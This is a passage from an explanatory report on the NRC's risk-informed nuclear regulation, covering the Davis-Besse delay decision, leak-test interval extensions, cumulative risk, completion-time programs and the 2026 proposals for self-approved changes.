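4. FirstEnergy put the probability of core damage after such a break at 0.0027. The NRC used this figure and obtained a ΔCDF of 0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.
5. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the added probability of core damage was about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The staff rounded this to 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000.

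Whether this was acceptable depended on how the staff expressed it.

| Measure | NRC's estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF while the plant runs uninspected | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 10⁻⁵ per year |
| ΔCDF averaged over a full year | 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 10⁻⁵ per year |
| Added probability of core damage over the seven weeks | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷, from the guide on repair times |

GAO used the first measure and concluded that the risk was too high. Two years later, NRC officials argued for the second, which the consultants called "at best unusual". The averaging seems defensible, because analysts do the same when they convert a 14-day generator repair to a yearly figure. But the estimate was also ten times higher than the separate limit in the NRC's guide on repair times.

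The staff also did not calculate how uncertain the estimate was. They told the consultants that it was accurate to within a factor of two or three, without explaining why. If the yearly average was too low by a factor of only two, the correct figure would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the limit. Even if the first measure was too high by a factor of three, the correct figure would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is also above the limit.

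Some of the assumptions were also poor. FirstEnergy left the four nozzles at the center of the head out of its calculation because another analysis had found that they would not crack around their circumference. Workers later found cracks through the walls of three of them, one of which also had a crack around its circumference. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people involved, who gave conflicting accounts of where the 0.02 had come from.

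The largest omission was corrosion. NRC staff assumed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. The consultants replied that evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid, which makes it more corrosive. Published tests had found that acid dripping onto hot carbon steel could remove about four inches a year.

### What the staff concluded about the five principles

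The table compares the staff's conclusions in September 2001 with those in a February 2003 NRC report, written after the agency learned about the cavity. GAO and its consultants describe both sets of conclusions.

| Principle | September 2001 | February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Met | Not met, because coolant had leaked from the reactor for an extended period |
| Defense in depth | Not met, because the required inspections could miss leaking nozzles | Not met, because poor maintenance had weakened the plant's defenses |
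| Safety margins | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, because the plant relied on a lining that was not designed to hold the pressure |
| Small increase in risk | Not met, because the estimate was close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain | Not met, because the estimate exceeded the limit |
| Monitoring | Not met, because the required inspections could miss leaking nozzles | Not met, because nothing ensured that anyone would detect and manage the leaks |

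Later in the autumn of 2001, the staff decided that the plant probably failed the compliance principle too. GAO could not find their reason.

FirstEnergy offered precautions meant to change this assessment. It would lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F, which would slow the cracking slightly, and assign an operator to be ready to start emergency cooling. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Others thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but the NRC later learned that the operator would also have regular duties.

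GAO found no record of how these measures satisfied the principles that the plant had not met in September. The explanation that the NRC sent in December 2002 contained a four-page evaluation, in which the agency reasoned that the public had adequate protection if a nozzle was unlikely to fail. This reasoning addresses the fourth principle but barely addresses the others.

### A guide written for a different decision

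The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe, so the staff used the guidance for license amendments, including the 1998 version of the guide. They justified this by finding a special circumstance, because a known hazard was much more likely than they had thought and the inspection rules were not good enough to detect it.

The principles were relevant, since it is reasonable to ask whether a plant with possible cracks still has enough margin and enough layers of protection. The difficulty was deciding what to do when a plant did not.

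If a licensee makes a weak case for an amendment, the NRC refuses the amendment and the existing requirement stays in force. At Davis-Besse, refusing the delay meant ordering a plant to shut down, and the staff came to believe that they had to justify the shutdown. The guide did not specify what they should do if an operating plant failed some of the principles.

The plant's license prohibited any leak from the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But NRC officials thought they could not order a shutdown for a license violation without direct proof of a leak. In what GAO called a Catch-22, they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down for inspection.

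FirstEnergy also asked why December 31 was safer than any other date. The staff had no technical answer, because they had chosen that date to give plants five months to prepare.

According to the consultants, senior manager Brian Sheron asked the staff at the November 28 meeting whether they could accept operation until February 16, and three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The second question favored letting the plant run, because a person who lacks enough evidence to call it safe may also lack enough to call it unsafe.

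### The NRC's reply

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, issued a report criticizing the decision. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. The Commission unanimously rejected four of Bell's five findings and accepted the fifth only in part.

Bell had concluded that the NRC staff allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve answered that the staff had allowed it only after agreeing unanimously that the delay raised no significant safety concern. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to confirm or refute Bell's conclusion.

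Bell had also found that the NRC appeared to require absolute proof of danger before it would act. Meserve denied this. He said that the staff needed proof of a leak only to cite a license violation, and that their draft order had a different basis. In his view, the NRC would have issued that order if FirstEnergy had not justified its new date.

Meserve argued mainly that the staff had been right about the question they were considering. They had predicted the type and size of the cracks, and the inspection found cracks within that range. He wrote that it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn the decision because of corrosion that nobody knew about at the time.

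This is a fair defense of the staff's predictions about cracks, but it is weak evidence for their risk estimate. A plant with a one-in-100 chance of an accident, 2,000 times the NRC's estimate, would also usually get through seven weeks unharmed. The staff also knew in November 2001 that inspections had not covered all the nozzles and that the data on cracks were limited.

Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they and FirstEnergy understood the precautions the same way. He said the confusion about the operator was quickly resolved and did not affect the risk assessment.

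The NRC (2004) later objected that GAO's draft report was not balanced. The agency disputed that its estimate had exceeded acceptable levels and said it had to rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. It also rejected GAO's recommendation for specific guidance on shutdowns, arguing that existing rules were sufficient in most cases and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones. GAO accepted that managers needed flexibility and did not necessarily dispute the decision itself, but concluded that the process lacked credibility.

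### Why the NRC let the plant run

A bad risk estimate is only part of the explanation. The estimate omitted corrosion, and the consultants thought a proper calculation would have shown a clear need for prompt shutdown. But even the flawed estimate exceeded two of the three limits in the table, and the staff had already called it highly uncertain, so they had reason to stop the plant or at least investigate further.

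Missing information better explains why nobody expected the cavity. Much of it existed, but the people who made the decision did not have it or did not understand it. In 2000 a Davis-Besse engineer showed the NRC's inspector at the plant a photograph of rust-colored streaks on the vessel head, and the inspector did not report it. GAO's consultants reported that headquarters staff apparently never contacted the inspector during their review. Workers had removed fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the ducts and housing of the air coolers. French regulators had responded to similar cracking with much more frequent inspections.

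The NRC accepted some responsibility for this, acknowledging that its activities during the plant's April 2000 refueling shutdown showed an institutional failure (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*). The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. But the task force mainly examined why nobody had prevented the corrosion, and did not assess the shutdown decision in detail.

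But missing information cannot explain why the plant kept running despite the staff's own objections in September. The remaining possibility is that a favorable risk estimate outweighed the other principles. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the delay largely because of the estimate. Another had ignored it, and one wanted the plant shut down because he thought the data were too poor to support any estimate. The consultants concluded that the estimate played an important role but that nobody would ever know how large.

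The evidence for this last explanation is incomplete, but it fits the NRC's written reasons, which rest mainly on the low probability of a nozzle failure. The risk estimate looked favorable because the staff expressed it as a one-in-200,000 chance over seven weeks. Once they had accepted it, they seem to have used it in place of evidence about margins, defense in depth and monitoring.

The delay may have added little danger from corrosion, which had developed over several years. According to an estimate in an internal 2003 NRC memo, the lining would have lasted at least another year. But in two later tests on a spare vessel head, the linings burst at 2,000 and 2,700 pounds per square inch. Davis-Besse ran at about 2,185, so no one could be sure that the plant was safe to run for another seven weeks.

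### The case against relying on PRAs

GAO's consultants argued that the uncertainty in the Davis-Besse estimate was so large that the number had little value. They also criticized the guide for not being specific enough about uncertain results or poorly understood events. They thought that, in practice, a PRA could account for anything from 0 to 100 percent of an NRC decision, depending on who made it.

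Some parts of a plant are also harder to model than others. The task force asked the NRC to evaluate its methods for estimating the risk from passive components (those with no moving parts, such as the reactor vessel). By 2004 the agency had postponed this work indefinitely, partly for lack of resources.

The influence of management is even harder to assess. The task force found that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety, for example by cleaning up boric acid without finding its source. In a company survey in November 2003, after the cavity was discovered, about 17 percent of employees and contractors still thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. GAO wanted the NRC to assess management directly, as regulators in several other countries did. The NRC refused because it considered such assessments subjective and did not want to interfere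 in management. It therefore had to infer the quality of management from inspections and equipment problems.

These are strong objections to letting a risk estimate decide a case, but they do not show that the NRC would do better without PRAs. Traditional engineering also failed at Davis-Besse. The 1993 judgment about leaks was wrong, and the inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation that hid some of the nozzles. GAO recommended that the NRC keep using PRAs but document their assumptions and uncertainties, and tell decision-makers how to weigh PRA results against other evidence.

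The consultants cited an earlier case as a model. In the early 1980s, analysts calculated that the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency were very unlikely to fail. In 1983, the automatic shutdown did not work properly during incidents at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The industry then improved its shutdown systems despite the low estimates of failure, because the estimates were too uncertain to rely on.

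## Monitoring after a change and the sum of many changes

Under the fifth principle, the licensee monitors the plant after a change to check that the assumptions behind the approval still hold. The NRC is most concerned about changes that affect many components at once. If a licensee starts testing a class of valves less often, an unexpected form of wear could develop in all of them before anyone notices.

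### What the licensee has to do

The licensee proposes a monitoring program in its application. In the 2018 guide, the NRC expects the program to do the following:

- follow trends in equipment performance and compare them with the assumptions in the engineering analysis and the PRA;
- find the cause when equipment fails or performs worse than expected, and establish whether the same cause could affect other equipment;
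- correct the problem before it compromises safety, and keep it from happening again;
- give the closest attention to the equipment that matters most to safety.

For example, if a valve failed because someone had operated it dry, the licensee would have to replace it and also look at other valves that work under similar conditions.

When the analysis is uncertain, the licensee can learn more by introducing the change gradually. A licensee with 200 similar valves could lengthen the test interval for 40 of them and wait for the results. If the longer interval turned out to hide a problem, the other 160 valves would still be on the old schedule. But the licensee has to wait for most of the savings.

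Licensees already collect much of the necessary data because 10 CFR 50.65, the Maintenance Rule, requires them to monitor how effective their maintenance is. The NRC lets a licensee use that program for the fifth principle if it covers the affected equipment in enough detail. But a licensee might monitor only whole trains, which are sets of equipment that work together, such as a pump with its valves and power supply. If a change affects one type of valve, the licensee may need to record failures valve by valve.

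Licensees can rarely observe equipment under real accident conditions, so they use the closest substitute. They can record how the diesel generators respond when the plant needs them, run tests that resemble an accident, or measure battery voltage. NRC reviewers are supposed to check that these measures reflect the risk. A pump that starts in every monthly test, for instance, might still fail after several hours in a hot room.

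The licensee does not have to report the results to the NRC, but keeps them at the plant, where inspectors can examine them. This spares the agency a lot of routine data, but the NRC may not learn of a bad trend unless an inspector looks for it and reports it. At Davis-Besse, the inspector did not pass on the photograph of the vessel head.

### What a run of successful tests can prove

It takes a lot of data to confirm that a failure probability is low. Suppose a component has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a run of n successes would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

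(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

To confirm at this confidence level that a generator fails no more than once in 100 starts, a licensee needs about 300 starts without a failure. If it has two generators and tests each one monthly, it gets 24 starts a year and needs 12.5 years. If the NRC allowed it to test every three months instead, it would need 37.5 years.

Deterioration can also go unnoticed for some time. If the failure probability doubled from one in 100 to one in 50, there would still be a 62 percent chance of no failures in a year's 24 tests. Even at one in 20, the chance would be 29 percent.

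Licensees can get answers sooner by combining their data. Twenty-five plants with two generators each would collect 300 starts in six months. But this works only if the machines and their maintenance are similar, because one neglected generator has little effect on a good average. Physical measurements can also help, since a battery's voltage may start to fall well before the battery fails.

Nobody can monitor core damage frequency in this way. To confirm a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year from experience alone, the industry would need about 150,000 reactor-years without core damage, which 100 reactors would take 1,500 years to accumulate. Detecting an increase of 10⁻⁶ would take far longer.

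Licensees therefore monitor components and use the results to update the PRA. This checks some of the numbers in the model but is a poor check on rare combinations of failures. In the earlier blackout example, the probability that both generators fail was 0.002. Confirming that figure would require starting both generators together about 1,500 times, which would take 125 years at one test a month. Component data also cannot reveal an accident sequence that the analysts left out.

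### Testing containments every 15 years

The fifth principle is hardest to apply when a licensee reduces testing, because it then gives up some of the evidence that would show whether the change was safe. This happened with the integrated leak-rate test, in which workers raise the pressure inside the containment to the peak expected after a major pipe break and measure how much leaks out.

Plants originally had to do the test three times in ten years. The test is expensive and can delay restart after a shutdown. In 1995 the NRC began letting plants with good results test once in ten years, which it called "a cautious, evolutionary approach". A draft of NUREG-1493, the technical study behind the new rule, estimated that this step would raise risk imperceptibly and eliminate about 83 percent of the remaining cost of leak testing.

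From about 2002, the NRC also granted one-time extensions to 15 years. About 75 reactors had received one by September 2012, when a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed making the longer interval routine. The transcript of that meeting is the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices* (2012).

To qualify for the routine 15-year interval, a plant had to pass two consecutive tests at least 24 months apart. If it later failed one, it had to correct the problem and pass a new test before restarting. It then had to pass another within 48 months before it could return to the 15-year interval.

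### The estimated increase in risk

The industry based its case on *Risk Impact Assessment of Extended Integrated Leak Rate Testing Intervals* (2008) by EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. EPRI concluded that the extension carried a small risk if plants maintained their performance and defense in depth. The NRC staff agreed and found that the change met all five principles.

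The extension has little effect on CDF, except at plants whose emergency pumps need pressure in the containment. The NRC requires those plants to assess the effect on CDF separately. For other plants, the main measure was LERF, though the analysts also estimated radiation doses to the population and the probability of containment failure after core damage.

To estimate LERF, the analysts counted only leaks large enough to cause a large early release and likely to be missed by other tests and inspections. They represented such a leak as 100 times the allowable leakage rate, and found none in 217 past tests. They assumed that every such leak would lead to an early release, which probably overstates the risk.

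John Stetkar, a member of the subcommittee, questioned two other parts of the analysis. The analysts had assumed that the probability of an undetected leak rises in proportion to the test interval, so going from 10 to 15 years raises it by half. That estimate would be too low if deterioration speeds up with age. EPRI had included a separate model of corrosion, but the NRC staff had not questioned the general assumption. The staff thought cautious assumptions elsewhere and the other principles would cover any error.

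Stetkar's second objection was to how EPRI's analysts handled a survey of six experts. They discarded the lowest set of estimates because their statistical method could not handle the zeros in it, and then discarded the highest set as well. By Stetkar's reading, the other four experts put the probability of an undetected leak at roughly 0.02 percent for a leak of 100 times the allowable rate and about 1 percent for a leak of twice the allowable rate. He pointed out that other statistical methods can handle zeros, and he wanted to see the highest estimates. His complaint seems fair, because an expert with an unusually high estimate may have thought of something that the others missed.

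The test record alone could not have produced such a low figure. With no large leaks in 217 tests, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/217, or about 1.4 percent, 70 times the experts' estimate for a leak of that size.

A rough calculation for an invented plant shows how much this could matter. The plant has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the probability of a large undetected leak is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when it tests three times in ten years. Testing once in 15 years makes the interval 4.5 times as long. If the leak probability grows in proportion, it rises by 7 × 10⁻⁴, and ΔLERF is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 7 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, well within the range that the NRC calls very small. If the initial leak probability were 1.4 percent instead, ΔLERF would be about 10⁻⁶, the most that the NRC would normally consider.

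The second result is pessimistic because it is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. William Shack, who chaired the meeting, was less interested in the experts' figures than in the older study, NUREG-1493, which had found that the allowable leakage rate could rise ten to a hundredfold without much effect on the estimated dose to the population. If that is right, a moderate leak matters little to total risk, however often it occurs.

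Another member, Harold Ray, was uncomfortable with that conclusion. He asked what the test was for if the NRC could accept frequent small leaks as long as they did not affect LERF. As with land contamination, a leak can be serious without counting as a large early release.

### Inspections in place of the test

The NRC relied on inspections and tests as well as the risk estimate. Licensees have to inspect the accessible surfaces of the containment before each leak-rate test and during at least three other shutdowns in a 15-year interval. They also continue to test individual seals and valves, where most leaks occur.

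These substitutes have gaps. Inspectors cannot see corrosion on surfaces they cannot reach, and the NRC staff acknowledged that methods for examining those areas were not yet commercially viable. Operators of many boiling water reactors would probably notice a large leak during normal operation because the containment has nitrogen in it, but most large pressurized water reactors lack this advantage.

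The NRC had also relaxed the tests of individual parts. Plants with good results could test some seals only once every ten years, and the new guidance allowed up to 75 months between tests of isolation valves, which close off pipes that pass through the containment wall. So the licensee could be relying on local tests to make up for less frequent overall tests while also doing those local tests less often.

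Industry data showed that valves on longer test intervals failed about one-tenth as often between 1996 and 2010 as valves in general had before 1995. Brian Lee of the NRC staff credited better maintenance. Ray suggested that workers may also have learned when to test a valve and what to do beforehand so that it would pass.

The data also reflect a selection effect, because a valve had to pass two tests before moving to a longer interval. They are good evidence that the longer intervals did not cause widespread failures, but they cannot rule out that the same valves would have done better with more frequent tests.

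Past success can also be misleading for a single component. Stetkar described a plant whose main steam isolation valves had passed their tests for many years. Then, in one test, two or three stayed open far too long because of a problem that had been developing unnoticed.

### What later tests found

The staff told the subcommittee that no plant had reported a failed test after extending its interval to 15 years. Stetkar asked how many plants had done such a test, and Lee said about five. His colleague George Thomas thought the number was probably much higher but did not have the figure, because licensees normally report a test to the NRC only if it fails.

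The 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 45 percent after five successes and no failures, but it would be about 4 percent after 75 successes and no failures. Shack expected most of the 75 reactors to do their tests between 2010 and 2015, and the staff promised to find out how many had already done them.

Ray also asked why the limit was 15 years and not 20 or 30. The staff replied that they wanted to proceed cautiously, and that a plant with a 20-year license renewal should have at least one test during that period. This is a sensible reason for a limit even if the risk calculation would allow a longer interval, because nobody could check the calculation without tests.

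In July 2023 the NRC issued a revised guide to leak testing that accepts intervals of up to 15 years. Some plants had lengthened their intervals in smaller steps. In 2020 Entergy asked to extend the interval at its Grand Gulf plant from 11.5 to 13.5 years, after the NRC had approved an extension from 10 to 11.5. The two-year extension was modest, but it would bring the interval to about four times the average under the original rule.

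### Twelve very small changes

Suppose a licensee makes twelve separate requests over several years, and each adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to CDF. Each increase counts as very small, but together they add 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC would not normally have considered a single request for all twelve changes.

The total increase may not be alarming. If the plant started with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵, its CDF is now about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, still well below 10⁻⁴. The licensee may also have made improvements that lowered CDF by more than the twelve changes raised it. But at 9 × 10⁻⁷ each, the licensee could make 88 such changes in all before CDF reached 10⁻⁴, and the plant would then be much less safe than the one the NRC originally licensed.

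The sum of the individual estimates can also be too low. Suppose a plant has two generators that fail independently, each once in 50 starts. One change doubles the first generator's failure probability, and a later change doubles the second's. As in the earlier example, the plant loses grid power 0.04 times a year, and the crew has a 0.05 probability of failing to restore power in time.

| | Probability that both generators fail | Frequency of core damage from blackouts |
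|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| After one change | 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After both changes | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

If analysts assess each change against the original plant, each adds 8 × 10⁻⁷ and counts as very small. These figures sum to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the two changes together add 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the analysts update the PRA after the first change, the second adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is too much to count as very small.

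### What the NRC asks licensees to track

The 2011 version of the guide already stated that the decision process should track and consider cumulative effects. The 2018 version keeps this expectation but sets no separate numerical limit on the sum of past increases.

Section 6.3.2 of the 2018 guide contains the details. Ideally, the PRA behind a new request already includes the effects of earlier changes. If some changes that the licensee has submitted to the NRC are not yet in the PRA, the licensee should list them in the new application, with the following information:

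- the calculated change in CDF and LERF for each one, and the equipment and procedures it affects;
- any qualitative arguments that the licensee used to justify it;
- any compensatory measures or other commitments;
- a summary of the monitoring results, where there are any, and how the licensee has taken them into account.

The licensee may also list past changes that reduced risk. The NRC says tracking would help show that a licensee does not use its PRA only "to systematically increase risk".

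Updating the PRA solves the problem in the generator example, but it can also make past increases harder to see. Once a change is in the PRA, its effect becomes part of the plant's baseline, and section 6.3.2 no longer requires the licensee to list the change. After the twelve changes above, the licensee would measure a thirteenth against a baseline CDF of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. A reviewer would see the new total, if the licensee had to provide one, but not necessarily how much of it came from earlier approvals.

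The NRC does ask for that history, including the trends in CDF and LERF, when a result approaches or slightly exceeds a limit. It would probably ask for it if a plant requested an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷, since the next region starts at 10⁻⁶. It might not ask for an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁷, although 34 such increases would also add up to more than 10⁻⁵.

A simple remedy would be to give every reviewer a running total of changes in a plant's estimated risk since a fixed date. This would show whether the estimated risk was drifting upward, but not whether the plant was gradually losing safety margin or defense in depth in ways the PRA does not model. Licensees would also have to recalculate old estimates whenever they improved the PRA, because otherwise the effect of a better model could be mistaken for a change in the plant.

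There is little public evidence on how consistently licensees and the NRC track cumulative risk, and the evidence from the leak-test case is mixed. Antonio Zoulis, an NRC risk analyst, recalled reviewing two applications in which licensees counted the risk of both the earlier extension, from about three years between tests to ten, and the new one, from ten to 15. But in 2012 the staff could not say how many plants had tested their containments after the longer interval, even though the NRC had granted about 75 extensions and was preparing to make them routine.

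## Who decides, and how the framework has worked in practice

Someone has to judge whether a change meets the five principles. The NRC can review each change, approve a method that the licensee then applies, or let the licensee approve its own changes under general criteria.

| Arrangement | What the NRC approves beforehand | What the licensee decides alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC review | The change itself | Whether to ask | Debris exemptions at South Texas |
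| Approved method | The method and its limits | Each use of the method | Calculated repair times |
| Self-approval | Only the general criteria | Whether a change meets them | Changes under 10 CFR 50.59 |

When the NRC reviews a change, people who don't profit from it examine it before it takes effect, and they may ask about something the licensee overlooked. Members of the public can also request a hearing on a license amendment, which they cannot do when a licensee approves its own change. But review can be slow. The South Texas review took about four years and involved more than 400 questions.

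The NRC has shorter procedures for simple requests. Since 2021 it has offered a streamlined review, the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations, for issues of very low safety significance. New hearing rules apply to proceedings that the agency announces from December 3, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under these rules, most contested amendments will follow a track meant mainly for applications with a 12-month schedule. An amendment goes on a faster track if it relies on a "traveler", a standard change to the technical specifications that the NRC has approved for use at many plants.

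### Calculating how long a repair may take

The technical specifications normally set a fixed completion time for repairing each piece of equipment. If the repair takes longer, the licensee usually has to shut the reactor down. Under a risk-informed completion-time program, the NRC approves a method for calculating the time, and the licensee applies it without asking the NRC about each repair. South Texas adopted the first such program in 2007.

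The Nuclear Energy Institute described the method in a 2006 guideline, NEI 06-09. During one period of repairs, the licensee may add at most 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage and 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a large early release. No repair may use the calculated time for more than 30 days. For core damage, the time limit in days is

T = 365 × 10⁻⁵ / (CDF during the repair − normal CDF)

At the invented plant, CDF rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year when one diesel generator is out of service. The formula gives 61 days, so the 30-day cap applies. If one in ten of the added accidents leads to a large early release, the limit on releases also gives 61 days.

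Suppose a steam-driven cooling pump also fails on day 10, raising CDF to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The first ten days have used about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowance. At the new rate, the remaining 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ lasts 6.4 days, so the licensee has to restore one of the machines by about day 16. Separate fixed times for the generator and the pump would not account for how much worse it is to lose both.

The five principles apply to this program as follows:

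- **Compliance.** The NRC writes the program into the plant's technical specifications, so a longer repair needs no exemption.
- **Defense in depth.** The plant temporarily has one generator instead of two. The licensee may not use the program to take both out of service for planned work. It also has to take precautions, such as postponing work on the other generator, once the added probability of core damage reaches 10⁻⁶, which happens after about six days in this example.
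- **Safety margins.** The remaining generator carries the same load as before and keeps its margin. But if it fails during the repair, the plant has no other diesel generator.
- **Risk.** One 30-day repair a year would raise the plant's average CDF by 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the NRC's middle region.
- **Monitoring.** The licensee records how long equipment is out of service and periodically checks the accumulated risk.

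The periodic check is necessary because each repair has its own allowance. A licensee that used the full 10⁻⁵ allowance twice a year would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year to CDF, a larger increase than the NRC would normally consider in a request.

The allowance is also 20 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the NRC's repair-time guide at the time of Davis-Besse. The main justification for the higher limit is that the program calculates the risk of the plant's actual condition, including any other equipment out of service, whereas a fixed extension relies on one calculation for a typical condition.

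With an approved method, one error can affect many decisions. If losing the generator actually raised CDF by 3 × 10⁻⁴, the correct limit would be 12 days, but the licensee would keep allowing itself 30 until someone found the mistake. If the NRC reviewed each extension, a reviewer would at least have another chance to find it.

### What the safety record can show

Core-damage accidents are too rare to show whether these arrangements have made plants safer or more dangerous, so the NRC also studies precursors, which are events or conditions that had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. It calls a precursor significant if that chance was at least one in a thousand. Davis-Besse had a significant precursor in 2002, and the agency identified no others in the next 20 years.

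That is encouraging but limited evidence. About 100 reactors over 20 years give some 2,000 reactor-years, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per reactor-year. The underlying rate could still have been as high as one significant precursor every seven years across the fleet.

Lesser precursors are more common and give more information, but a small change in their rate is still hard to detect. Suppose the country averages ten a year, and looser requirements raise the average to 11. The yearly count would typically vary by about three by chance. To detect the increase with reasonable confidence, analysts would need more than 80 years of data from before the change and as many from after it.

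Even a clear fall in precursors would not show that the guide had caused it. Over the same period, licensees changed their maintenance, some plants closed, and the NRC ordered additional precautions after Fukushima. Analysts could compare plants that use risk-informed programs with plants that don't, but a company that can afford a good PRA may also run its plant better.

CDF estimates are even harder to interpret, because they also change when analysts revise an assumption or add fires or earthquakes to the PRA.

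Counting approvals and refusals would not settle the matter either, because licensees talk to the staff before and during a review and can withdraw or rewrite a weak request. South Texas, for example, would count as an approval, though the review forced the licensee to abandon its first model.

Checking the assumptions behind particular approvals provides more useful evidence. If a licensee predicted that a valve would fail once in 1,000 demands, inspectors can compare that prediction with how often the valve actually failed. Such comparisons could reveal a pattern of optimistic predictions, though they would not show the effect on CDF precisely.

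### Complaints about cost and about relief

The industry's main complaint is that NRC requirements and reviews are too expensive for the safety they provide. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) argues that risk-informed reforms can make the agency more efficient while keeping its safety mandate. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

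In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC estimates that it and the industry would save $1.86 billion in total, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. Power Magazine counts 17 separate measures in the package, from siting rules to license renewals, and the total doesn't show how much of the savings would come from letting licensees use risk estimates to approve their own changes.

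Defenders of stricter review can reply that some of the cost pays for protection against mistakes in the analysis. At South Texas, for example, the staff's questions led to a method that depended less on uncertain assumptions. This argument is weaker for routine requests that the NRC has already approved at dozens of similar plants.

Another complaint is that licensees mostly use risk analysis to get relief from requirements. This is plausible because a licensee chooses whether to make a request and pays for the analysis, so it has little financial reason to ask for a stricter rule. The guide tells licensees to look for places where the plant needs more protection, but they don't have to submit an application if they find one.

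However, the NRC usually adds requirements through its own rules and orders. For example, operating experience and risk studies led it to adopt the rules on complete power losses and failed automatic shutdowns. A count of license amendments would omit these requirements and make risk-informed regulation look more one-sided than it has been.

This balance depends on the NRC remaining willing to add requirements. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, including by setting stringent thresholds for requiring design changes once a reactor is under construction.

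The July proposal would also reduce the number of accidents that some safety analyses must cover. Under draft guidance, a disturbance that would start an accident less than once in a million reactor-years would generally need no evaluation, unless another regulation required it. Existing licensees could choose to adopt the new definitions, and the NRC acknowledges that some events could then no longer be considered.

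The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers this approach viable but suggests adding limits on consequences for each category of event. With a frequency threshold alone, analysts would treat two equally rare events alike even if one could cause far more harm.

### What licensees can change on their own

Self-approval already has detailed rules. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee cannot change the technical specifications on its own. It also needs an amendment for any other change that would do one of the following:

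1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the plant's safety analysis report;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a different type of accident possible;
6. make a malfunction with a different result possible;
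7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier to radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the safety case relies on.

The licensee keeps a written evaluation of each change it approves this way and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The Commission adopted the present criteria in 1999, after licensees had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. It did not let licensees use PRA results in these evaluations but recognized that it might later. The NRC now argues that PRAs are mature enough for this use, and that a very small calculated increase in risk is good evidence that a change does not undermine the plant's basic safety case.

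The proposed section 50.59(e) would let a licensee use PRA results to satisfy the first two criteria, on accident frequency and malfunctions. The other six would stay in force, and licensees could still use the existing kinds of qualitative evaluation. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the limits per reactor-year would be:

- ΔCDF below 5 × 10⁻⁷;
- ΔLERF below 5 × 10⁻⁸;
- total CDF below 10⁻⁴;
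- total LERF below 10⁻⁵.

The proposal's limits on each change are half of Regulatory Guide 1.174's upper limits for a very small increase in risk. The proposal is also stricter about total risk, because under the guide total risk normally doesn't have to be calculated when an increase is that small.

The PRA would have to fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. A licensee could not use this route to extend the time allowed for generator repairs, because that limit is in the technical specifications.

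### A pump that fails more often

An invented example shows how the new test differs from the old one. A licensee wants to replace a cooling pump with a cheaper model. The old pump fails once in 1,000 demands, and the new one fails three times. The plant needs the pump 0.01 times a year on average, and if it fails then, the probability that other equipment won't prevent core damage is 0.02.

The frequency of core damage from this sequence rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.02) to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, so ΔCDF is 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the proposed limit. The licensee would have trouble arguing under the existing wording that tripling the failure probability was a minimal increase, but under the new test it could argue that the extra failures matter little because other equipment is available.

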